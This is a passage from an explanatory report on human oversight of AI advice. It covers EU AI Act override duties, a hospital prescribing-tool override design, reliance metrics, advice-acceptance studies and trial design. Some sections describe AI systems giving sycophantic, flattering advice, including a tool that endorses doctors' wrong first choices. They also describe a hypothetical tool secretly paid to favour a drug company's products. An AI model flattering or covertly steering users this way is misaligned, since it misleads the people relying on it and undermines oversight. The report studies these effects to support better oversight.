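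The required measures depend on what is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't specify how easy an override must be. A hospital could probably ask doctors to give a reason for overriding the system. Requiring a second person's approval for every override would be harder to defend if the doctor is the assigned overseer, because the doctor could not override the system alone.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. In other settings, it could also be useful to require a second approval for following an AI's recommendation, rather than rejecting it, when wrongly following it would do more harm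 than wrongly rejecting it.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system. An override button would not meet the oversight requirement if staff had no time or authority to press it.

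An override also does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment tool that ranks candidates. Recruiters can overrule it, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a main input to their decisions. The Act's high-risk list on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes AI intended to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Software that only picks a box for a parcel does not obviously belong in this category, but it could if the warehouse also used the software's override records to rate workers.

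These requirements do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed them:

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley, a law firm, lists medical devices among the products with the later date, so a hospital's prescribing tool would probably have until August 2028 if it counts as a medical device. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, where existing product law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems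 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

### A specification for a hospital prescribing tool

For the hospital whose AI checks prescriptions, the difficulty of an override could depend on how much harm the order might do and how quickly the patient needs treatment. Pharmacists and doctors would agree in advance which warnings belong in each row:

| Situation | What the doctor sees | How the doctor overrides |
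|---|---|---|
| Minor risk, such as mild nausea | A note beside the order, with no interruption | Carries on without responding |
| Moderate risk, or weak evidence of a serious one | An interruption that gives the risk, the evidence and an alternative | Chooses a reason from a short menu, or types one |
| Well-established risk of serious harm | A block on the order, with the risk and an alternative | Asks the on-call pharmacist to approve it |
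| Any of these, when a delay could seriously harm the patient | The same warning, with an "Urgent" button | Presses the button and prescribes at once, then gives a reason within an hour |

The block needs a time limit as well as the "Urgent" button, because a doctor may not realise at first that a delay is dangerous. If the pharmacist hasn't answered within ten minutes, the software should alert a second pharmacist and let the doctor proceed. It should also keep the order on the doctor's task list until someone approves, replaces or cancels it. A visible unfinished order would make it harder to overlook a patient who is going without a needed drug, as the four patients did in Strom and colleagues' trial.

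The reason menu should include "The patient has taken both drugs safely before", "The alternative is unsuitable", "The patient's record is wrong" and "I disagree with the evidence". The hospital's pharmacists would review these answers every month. When they repeatedly find the same reason to be correct, the designer should give the AI the missing information or withdraw the alert. Doctors should be able to see that their answers led to changes, since otherwise they have little incentive to choose carefully.

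The system should save enough about each override to reconstruct the decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests recording what the clinician saw, the confidence score, the model version and the information available about the case. The hospital should add the reason, the time taken and what happened to the patient. It should save the same details when doctors follow a recommendation, so that mistaken acceptances receive as much attention as mistaken overrides.

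The hospital should not rank doctors by how often they override the AI or set a target for acceptance. Doctors who have missed something dangerous would still hear about it from the pharmacist. The chief pharmacist, or a deputy on duty at night, should also have the authority to switch off a faulty alert for the whole hospital within minutes, without waiting for the supplier.

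## Checking that people still reject bad advice

Suppose the hospital rewords its prescribing tool and doctors start to accept 80% of its recommendations instead of 60%. They may now be accepting good recommendations they used to reject, or mistakes they used to catch. The acceptance rate is the same either way, so a designer has to find out which recommendations people accept and what happens afterwards.

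*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) measured acceptance and well-being in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies.

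The personal advice did not improve well-being measurably more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than the control group, but by the follow-up the two groups did not differ detectably. In both groups, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved more than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

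Well-being is a broad measure, so someone who follows good advice about job applications may improve their chances without feeling happier three weeks later. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how the advice compares with no conversation. Still, a company that looked only at the 75.6% could easily have assumed that its chatbot was improving people's lives.

People followed advice on serious matters too. Luettgau and colleagues used AI to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was, and over 60% of people followed advice that scored high. But they had little reason to refuse, because only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. The trial therefore shows that people readily act on mostly safe advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

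### Advice with absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did give people bad advice. In one experiment, 663 people in the UK considered everyday dilemmas. In one, they had agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then found they could get $300 online. A chatbot recommended the more selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for the advice, a second read only a summary of the situation, and a third read absurd reasons, including a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels".

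People given no reasons moved 6.94 points towards the chatbot's choice on the experiment's scale, while those given absurd reasons moved 6.93 points away from it. Pressure need not have caused this apparent boomerang effect, because people may have decided that an option supported by such poor arguments was bad. The wording may also have contributed, since the chatbot called its choice "definitely the best option" when it gave absurd reasons but only recommended it when it gave none. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise caution about it.

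Recommendations with sensible reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough and reject it if something is obviously wrong. Rejecting only obvious errors is a weak safeguard for the hospital, because a wrong dose usually looks much like a right one. The finding about reasons seems to conflict with the political experiments in which factual information made AI more persuasive, but the dilemmas were familiar, so the sensible reasons may have told people little they hadn't already thought of.

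Trust ratings did not measure how much the chatbot influenced people. In another of the experiments, people first used a chatbot that gave either relevant or off-topic advice. They rated the off-topic chatbot much less trustworthy, but its next recommendation influenced them about as much as the relevant chatbot's did.

### Measuring when people switch and when they hold firm

A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so Landes and colleagues could not count mistakes. Where there is a right answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose recording a person's answer before and after they see the AI's. They then calculate two measures from the cases where the person and the AI at first disagree:

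relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures would ideally equal 1. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. A doctor who had already chosen the recommended drug would have prescribed it anyway, and counting that as good reliance would make the tool look more useful than it was.

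Suppose doctors choose between two antibiotics, only one of which is right for each patient, and they disagree with the AI 200 times. The AI is right in 150 of these cases and the doctor in 50. The hospital tries a forceful message and one that leaves the choice to the doctor. Forceful wording tends to make messages slightly less persuasive, but suppose here it increases acceptance because doctors fear being blamed for ignoring a stern warning.

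| Result | Forceful message | Choice-preserving message | Doctors always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI was right (of 150) | 120 | 105 | 150 |
| Switches when the AI was wrong (of 50) | 40 | 15 | 50 |
| Acceptance | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Right decisions | 130 | 140 | 150 |

Doctors who read the forceful message accept more of the AI's recommendations but make ten fewer right decisions. They switch 80% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so they aren't distinguishing good advice from bad. Doctors who read the choice-preserving message switch 70% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong.

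However, the last column shows that doctors would make the most right decisions by following the AI every time. The AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, and even the more careful doctors reject 45 good recommendations along with 35 bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues make the related point that when errors follow no pattern and nobody can tell which recommendations are wrong, people do best to follow whichever is right more often, the AI or themselves.

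Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.3 times (45/35) as much harm as rejecting a right one, the choice-preserving message is better than always following the AI. The hospital therefore needs to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how often it happens.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Seven reported that an intervention improved it, five reported that an intervention made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis also argue that trust ratings can't replace these measures, since people may trust a system without judging its advice case by case.

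In most of the studies, participants answered before seeing the advice. The two measures require this, but it may make people think harder than they normally would. Doctors who usually see the AI's recommendation straight away might catch fewer mistakes at work than in such a test. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to doctors.

### When several AIs agree

A hospital might try to catch mistakes by consulting several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the use of several AIs with participants in Japan, who predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

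Three AIs improved accuracy over one from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but not reliably for reoffending. Five AIs brought no further benefit. Whether the AIs agreed made much more difference to how people used the advice. These are the results for panels of three, where "AI" in the two measures means the majority:

| Task | Relative AI reliance: all agree | Relative AI reliance: 2–1 split | Relative self-reliance: all agree | Relative self-reliance: 2–1 split |
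|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

When all three AIs agreed, people switched to right answers more often, but they also gave up more of their own right answers. Following the AIs when they agreed was partly sensible, because they were more accurate in those cases. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control which cases the AIs agreed on, so differences between the cases may explain some of the pattern.

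People reported feeling little pressure. After all 50 predictions, they rated how much they had felt pressured or found the AI pushy, from 0 to 6. The averages ranged from 1.10 to 1.59 and did not reliably rise with the number of AIs. In one of the nine groups, people who felt more pressure also switched more often (r = .42). But nine such tests would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time even if pressure had no effect.

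People rated the pressure they felt only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether they felt more when the AIs were unanimous. Some wrote that repeated opinions felt pressuring, while others treated the panel like a vote. Many people gave up right answers while reporting little pressure overall, so a low pressure score doesn't mean people are judging the advice well.

In panels of five, one dissenting AI reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. A 3–2 split lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy. For the hospital, this suggests consulting a few AIs and showing the doctor where they disagree and why. A unanimous panel can still be wrong, especially if its members learned from the same data. In this experiment, all the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases for each task.

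### Making people think first

Explanations meant to help people spot an AI's mistakes can have the opposite effect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people often take an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking what it says. They tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already used similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

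The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The think-first versions made people click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with immediate explanations and 48% of the time with the think-first versions. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate explanations and 27% of the time with the think-first versions. People without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so thinking first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

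Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with immediate explanations and 57% with the think-first versions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People caught more of the AI's mistakes but apparently made less use of its good advice. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a hospital, where a wrong prescription may do serious harm, but making people think before seeing a film recommendation would slow them down for little benefit.

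Users also rated the think-first versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the immediate explanations. They gave them slightly lower average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but these differences were not reliable. People who gave higher ratings for either tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who chose the version with the best ratings could therefore choose the one whose users catch the fewest mistakes.

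Buçinca and colleagues included the button partly because unrequested advice can provoke reactance. But a compulsory wait also limits what people can do, and the experiment did not measure whether they felt their freedom was threatened. A doctor who resents the wait may find a way around it. The hospital could require a first answer only for drugs that can cause serious harm, and measure whether doctors feel their freedom is threatened as well as counting their mistakes.

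Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Questioning the assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, but users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Combining the two appeared to be ineffective or even harmful, so adding questions is not a safe way to reduce over-reliance further.

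Professional judgements may be harder to improve. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three think-first designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such designs worsened automation bias, which the EU AI Act tells providers to address.

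A check that takes little effort seems more promising. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. If the hospital's tool shows a penicillin allergy, it could link to the entry in the patient's notes so the doctor can confirm it in seconds.

### Agreeable and flattering advice

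People can also accept bad advice because it is pleasant to hear. Agreeable advice tends to earn trust, as Maier and colleagues' chatbot did. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness, warmth and willingness to ask for advice from the same source again. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that experts liked GPT-4o because it flattered people.

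Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and how often people followed its advice. When they examined the components of sycophancy separately, they found that people who received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. This analysis was exploratory, and flattery may not have caused the difference, because people who seek praise may both attract more flattery and be more willing to act on advice.

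Akbulut and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues that suggest agreeable advice can do harm. AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and this advice could make people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. Repeated exposure could also leave them less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Someone who asks whether they were right to ignore a friend's message may feel better if the AI says yes, but may also be less likely to apologise. Refusing to apologise is sometimes right, so being less willing to apologise is only indirect evidence of worse judgement. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisers, warns more generally that an adviser designed around a person's preferences may reinforce what they already believe.

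The two measures of reliance can miss flattery because they count only disagreements. Suppose the prescribing tool learns each doctor's first choice and endorses 60 of the 150 wrong ones. That leaves 90 cases in which the doctor is wrong and the AI disagrees. If doctors still switch in 70% of these, relative AI reliance stays at 0.70, but doctors correct 63 mistakes instead of 105. Right decisions fall from 140 to 98 out of the original 200, although neither measure changes. The designer should therefore also count how often the AI endorses a wrong first choice, and compare its advice before and after it learns the doctor's choice.

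### Reactance as a defence against manipulation

If reactance makes people resist pressure, a designer who reduces reactance may also make them easier to manipulate. Suppose a drug company secretly paid for the hospital tool to favour its products. A doctor irritated by "You must prescribe this brand" might look for an alternative, but might not question a politer message. Pressure can be a useful warning when the adviser's interests differ from the user's. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of financial advisers who recommend the products that earn them the largest bonus.

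However, reactance is a response to pressure, not error. A correct warning can provoke it if the wording is bossy, as in *Polite But Boring?*, while wrong advice may not if it is polite, flattering or apparently unanimous. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot persuaded people by appealing to their values, without commands. A manipulator who knows that pressure puts people off can avoid using it.

Whether such indiscriminate resistance helps depends on how often the advice is bad. In the antibiotic example, suppose reactance reduced acceptance by ten percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong. Doctors would miss 15 corrections and avoid 5 mistakes, so they would make ten fewer right decisions. If the AI were instead wrong in 150 of the 200 disagreements, the same reactance would add ten right decisions. If all mistakes are equally harmful, indiscriminate resistance helps only when the adviser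 is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

Removing commands and giving people better ways to spot mistakes therefore makes sense for an honest and mostly accurate system. Thinking first might also help against manipulation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had tested this in longer conversations with a manipulative AI. A conversation also gives the AI many chances to influence someone after they have committed to a first answer.

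If the drug company's payments continued, softening the message would remove one of the doctor's few clues that something was wrong. The hospital should end the payments, or at least disclose them beside every recommendation they might affect.

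## Testing a design before and after release

Before release, a designer can use past cases to test whether people reject wrong advice, because the right answer is on record and nobody can be harmed. A hospital can't run that test on doctors who are treating real patients. The bakery's software, for example, can produce forecasts for days that are already over.

Suppose bakery managers often reject an AI tool's forecasts. They may dislike being told "You must bake 80 loaves", or they may want to change the number. A designer who softened the wording and made the forecast adjustable at the same time would not learn which change worked.

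### A trial that separates wording from control

A two-by-two trial tests every combination of two features. Here the wording is either forceful or suggestive, and the forecast is either fixed or adjustable. The percentages below are invented acceptance rates:

| Wording | Fixed forecast | Adjustable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "You must bake 80 loaves." | 50% | 64% |
| "Consider baking 80 loaves." | 56% | 66% |

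The trial could run like this:

1. Choose 20 past days on which the shop did not sell out, so that sales show the real demand.
2. Make the forecast wrong on six of those days by a believable amount, such as 110 loaves when customers bought 80. Keep the first day's forecast right, so that people don't dismiss the software at once.
3. Assign each participant at random to one of the four versions for all 20 days. Every version gives the same forecasts and the same reasons for them.
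4. On each day, ask for the participant's own order, show the forecast, and ask for a final order. Everyone may keep their own number. People with a fixed forecast can otherwise only take it exactly, while people with an adjustable one can take it and change it by up to 5 loaves.
5. Ask the freedom-threat questions after the last day, before anyone sees the real sales. Then explain that some forecasts were wrong on purpose.

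The designer can then calculate each effect separately:

wording effect = [(56 − 50) + (66 − 64)] / 2 = 4 points

control effect = [(64 − 50) + (66 − 56)] / 2 = 12 points

interaction = (66 − 64) − (56 − 50) = −4 points

In this example, control has a larger effect than wording. The interaction is the difference between the two wording effects, and it is negative because gentler wording helps less when people can change the forecast. Comparing freedom-threat scores in the same way would help show whether either change works by reducing reactance.

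The designer should repeat these calculations separately for the 14 right forecasts and the six wrong ones to check whether people have become better at telling them apart.

### What the first answer does to the test

Asking people for an order before showing them the forecast reveals who changed their mind, but it can also change how they treat the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs with help from an AI. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a problem, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they had seen the assessment from the start, and 65% if they had given their own diagnosis first.

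Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. When they had disagreed with it, they revised their diagnosis only about 5% of the time. The study included few radiologists, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a trial that always asks for a diagnosis first could underestimate acceptance at work.

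Laypeople may hold to their first answers less firmly. In an experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were correct. After they saw it and could change their answers, 43.2% were correct, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% among people who saw the assessment from the start.

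The bakery's designer could add a fifth group that sees the forecast immediately and gives only a final order. The difference in acceptance between that group and the matching one would show the effect of the extra question.

Asking people how confident they feel may have side effects too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films. Participants without AI or money at stake answered "I don't know" 17% of the time when they also had to rate their confidence, compared with 32% in a similar experiment without the ratings. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing, though the two experiments had different participants.

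### What to measure

No single measure can show that a design works, because each can improve for the wrong reason:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether people take the forecast, separately for right and wrong forecasts | The overall rate also rises when people accept more bad advice. |
| Accuracy | How far the final order is from the actual sales | People can do well by following a mostly accurate AI without checking it. |
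| Trust ratings | Answers to a short questionnaire after the last day | People may rate the software highly because it agrees with them. |
| Freedom threat | Answers to the threat questions before people see the sales | A low score may mean that people did not notice a restriction. |
| Later voluntary use | Whether people open the forecast when nobody requires it | People may return because it saves effort, or stop because they have learned to forecast well themselves. |

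Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, the most common behavioural measure. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures can show by itself whether people distinguished good advice from bad.

Raees and Papangelis avoid this problem by sorting decisions according to whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right, which gives eight combinations. A designer who records all three can later calculate any of the usual measures, including the two reliance measures that use only cases of disagreement. For a forecast, the designer must first define "right", for example as within 10 loaves of actual sales.

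Users' ratings of advice can also change without a change in their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

### How many people the trial needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power and 5% significance. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives a formula for comparing two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂:

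people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the trial needs:

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 people per group

*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389, so the exact method makes little difference.

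For a rating scale, the designer can express the difference in standard deviations, d:

people per group = 2 × 7.85 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. A difference of that size is a realistic target for a wording trial, because the rough estimate of forceful language's effect on persuasion through anger, −.05, roughly corresponds to it.

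Experiments with 50 people per group are much too small to detect such effects reliably. They would have about a 17% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, and about an 8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The chance would reach 80% only if acceptance rose from 50% to about 76%.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 people per group, a difference in acceptance must be at least about 19 percentage points to reach significance. If the true difference is 10 points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least nearly double that. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that wording has no effect, because the margin of error is also about 19 points either way.

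Fifty people per group is still large for research on how people use computers. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey in which the median user study at leading conferences had 20 participants. Groups of 50 are more useful for testing the effect of control, because they would have about a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 71%, as Dietvorst and colleagues found when they let people adjust a forecast.

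The two-by-two trial uses its participants efficiently because everyone contributes to both main comparisons. With 385 people for each wording, it needs 770 in total, or about 193 for each of the four versions. Testing the interaction takes far more people because, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect. The trial needs four times as many people if the interaction is as large as the main effect, and 16 (4²) times as many, or 12,320, if it is half as large.

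Few designers can recruit 12,320 people, so most should report the interaction as uncertain. If gentler wording has a significant effect with fixed forecasts but not with adjustable ones, they should not conclude from this that the two effects differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises this inference.

Collecting 20 decisions from each person helps, but less than 20 times as much, because a stubborn participant may refuse forecast after forecast. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 are worth:

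20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3 independent decisions

The trial would then need about 129 people per group for that comparison, instead of 385. The reduction is smaller for wrong forecasts because each person sees only six of them.

Designers also need to recruit extra people to replace those they exclude. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports two studies of AI support, one of which excluded 38% of its participants. At that rate, a designer would have to recruit 621 people to keep 385. The exclusions were uneven, as 143 of the 209 people excluded were in the group that had no AI. Uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, so the designer should also analyse the results with everyone included.

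### Faults that recruiting more people won't fix

Even a large trial measures only what participants predict about themselves if they imagine running a bakery and say whether they would follow the forecast. Asking them to place orders for past days is better, though online participants lack a manager's experience of dealing with customers when stock runs out. Half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed acknowledged the limits of using laypeople or tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Real managers should therefore take part before release, even if there are too few of them to detect small effects.

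Participants also need a reason to care whether they are right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and 8 did not mention payment. The studies that varied payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust.

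A trial without stakes could overestimate how readily people accept bad advice. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was almost always wrong about the questions, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those with no money at stake, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They still did worse than people who were paid the same way but had no AI, who got 27% right.

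The bakery trial could give each participant a £5 bonus and deduct 2p for every loaf wasted or customer turned away. It should not pay people for agreeing with the forecast. Kaur and colleagues advise deciding which behaviour to encourage before setting the amounts. The designer should also check that participants understand the payment, since only five of the 97 studies discussed how they explained it.

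Changing several things at once makes even a clear result hard to interpret. In their first experiment with money, Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the stakes only at the start, and the stakes did not reliably make people say "I don't know" more often. The stakes did have this effect in the next experiment, but the researchers had both added reminders before every question and removed the confidence ratings, so either change could be responsible.

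A wording trial should change only the command, without removing an exclamation mark or adding a reason. The designer should test the change in several pairs of sentences so that the result doesn't depend on one awkward phrase.

### When the effect changes with use

People's response to advice on the first day may not last. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, self-rated experts became less accepting of constant advice during a single session. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, repeated use affected people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness more than personalisation did. Yet of the 274 randomised trials reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026), only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

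Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of an algorithm into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that in week eight, managers who have never seen a forecast order well on 60% of days. Managers who see one for the first time that week order well on 66%, and managers who have used forecasts since week one order well on 62%. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the total effect is +2, so the software still helps but has lost most of its benefit. Long-term users may have started to ignore good forecasts or to follow bad ones, and the designer can tell which by comparing how often they accept right and wrong forecasts.

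To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. The people who stop show whether it has affected their own skill. For example, if managers who lose the algorithm's forecast in week eight then do worse than managers who never had it, they have probably come to depend on it.

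A simpler plan would show each manager the forecast on random days, but Monday's forecast could influence Tuesday's unaided order and bias the comparison. The staggered plan avoids this but leaves fewer people in each comparison. A chain with only 40 managers would do better to give half of them the forecast for two months, leave the others without it, and compare the two groups' results each week.

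### Reading the override log

After release, the hospital can't plant mistakes in its prescribing tool, but it can study the mistakes the tool makes by itself. Suppose three wards each receive 200 recommendations in a month and override 40 of them, a rate of 20%. Pharmacists later judge that 40 of the 200 recommendations in each ward were wrong. This invented log uses the four categories in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which separates following from overriding and right advice from wrong:

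| Ward | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Where the overrides occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 6 | 6 | 154 | Across many drugs |
| B | 8 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 31 after "You must" and 9 after "Consider" |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | All on allergy warnings |

Doctors in Ward A override 85% of the AI's wrong recommendations and about 4% of its right ones, so they are correcting its errors. The hospital should find out what information the doctors use that the AI lacks.

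Doctors in Ward B override 20% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, so they aren't telling the two apart. If the tool randomly words each recommendation as a command or a suggestion, using each wording 100 times, and doctors override 31 of the commands but 9 of the suggestions, the difference suggests reactance. Higher freedom-threat scores among doctors who see more commands would strengthen the case.

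If the wording were not randomly assigned, Ward B's overrides could have many other causes, such as tiredness or pride. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people knew that the AI's advice was 85% accurate. A treatment concerning their image made them follow the advice 4.5 percentage points less often and reduced their accuracy by 2.7 points. By the paper's rough calculation, the answers they chose instead of the AI's were right only about 25% of the time.

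Doctors in Ward C reject all 40 allergy warnings, half of them correctly, and accept everything else, including 20 wrong recommendations. They seem to have learned that allergy warnings are unreliable and to have stopped checking the rest. The hospital would miss this unless it broke the log down by type of recommendation, because the doctors override 50% of wrong advice and 12.5% of right advice overall, which makes Ward C look better than Ward B.

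A very low override rate needs the same scrutiny. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk later reoffended. The officials may have accepted many mistaken warnings, but these figures can't show how many, because the 3.2% also covers prisoners the system classified as lower-risk.

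To tell the wards apart, the hospital needs pharmacists to judge a random sample of both the recommendations doctors followed and those they overrode, without knowing what the doctor did in each case. Patients' outcomes are less reliable, because many patients recover despite a poor prescription. The log should record what the doctor saw, the reason for any override, the type of recommendation, and how many alerts the doctor had already seen that day.

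The hospital also needs to know what doctors would have prescribed without the advice. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a tool can record recommendations without showing them. If the hospital ran the tool this way for a month before release and doctors' choices already matched 80% of its recommendations, a 20% override rate afterwards could mean that the advice had not changed what doctors prescribed.

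### Results that should trigger a redesign

The hospital should decide before release which results will make it act, because people can explain away almost any figure once they have seen it. After one case of serious harm or one near miss, it should suspend that type of recommendation while pharmacists investigate. For less serious mistakes, pharmacists could review 100 accepted recommendations from each ward every month, and the designer could change the tool if ten or more were wrong. Ward A could not reach that limit, because its doctors followed only six wrong recommendations. A typical sample would contain 20 wrong recommendations in Ward B and 12 or 13 in Ward C.

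The right change depends on the pattern of results. In Ward B, the designer should remove the commands and then check whether doctors catch wrong advice more often, because gentler wording alone may only make them accept more of it. Ward C needs accurate allergy records and a quicker way to check the other recommendations. A designer could respond to reactance when the override rate is at least 10 percentage points higher after commands than after suggestions and freedom-threat scores are also higher.

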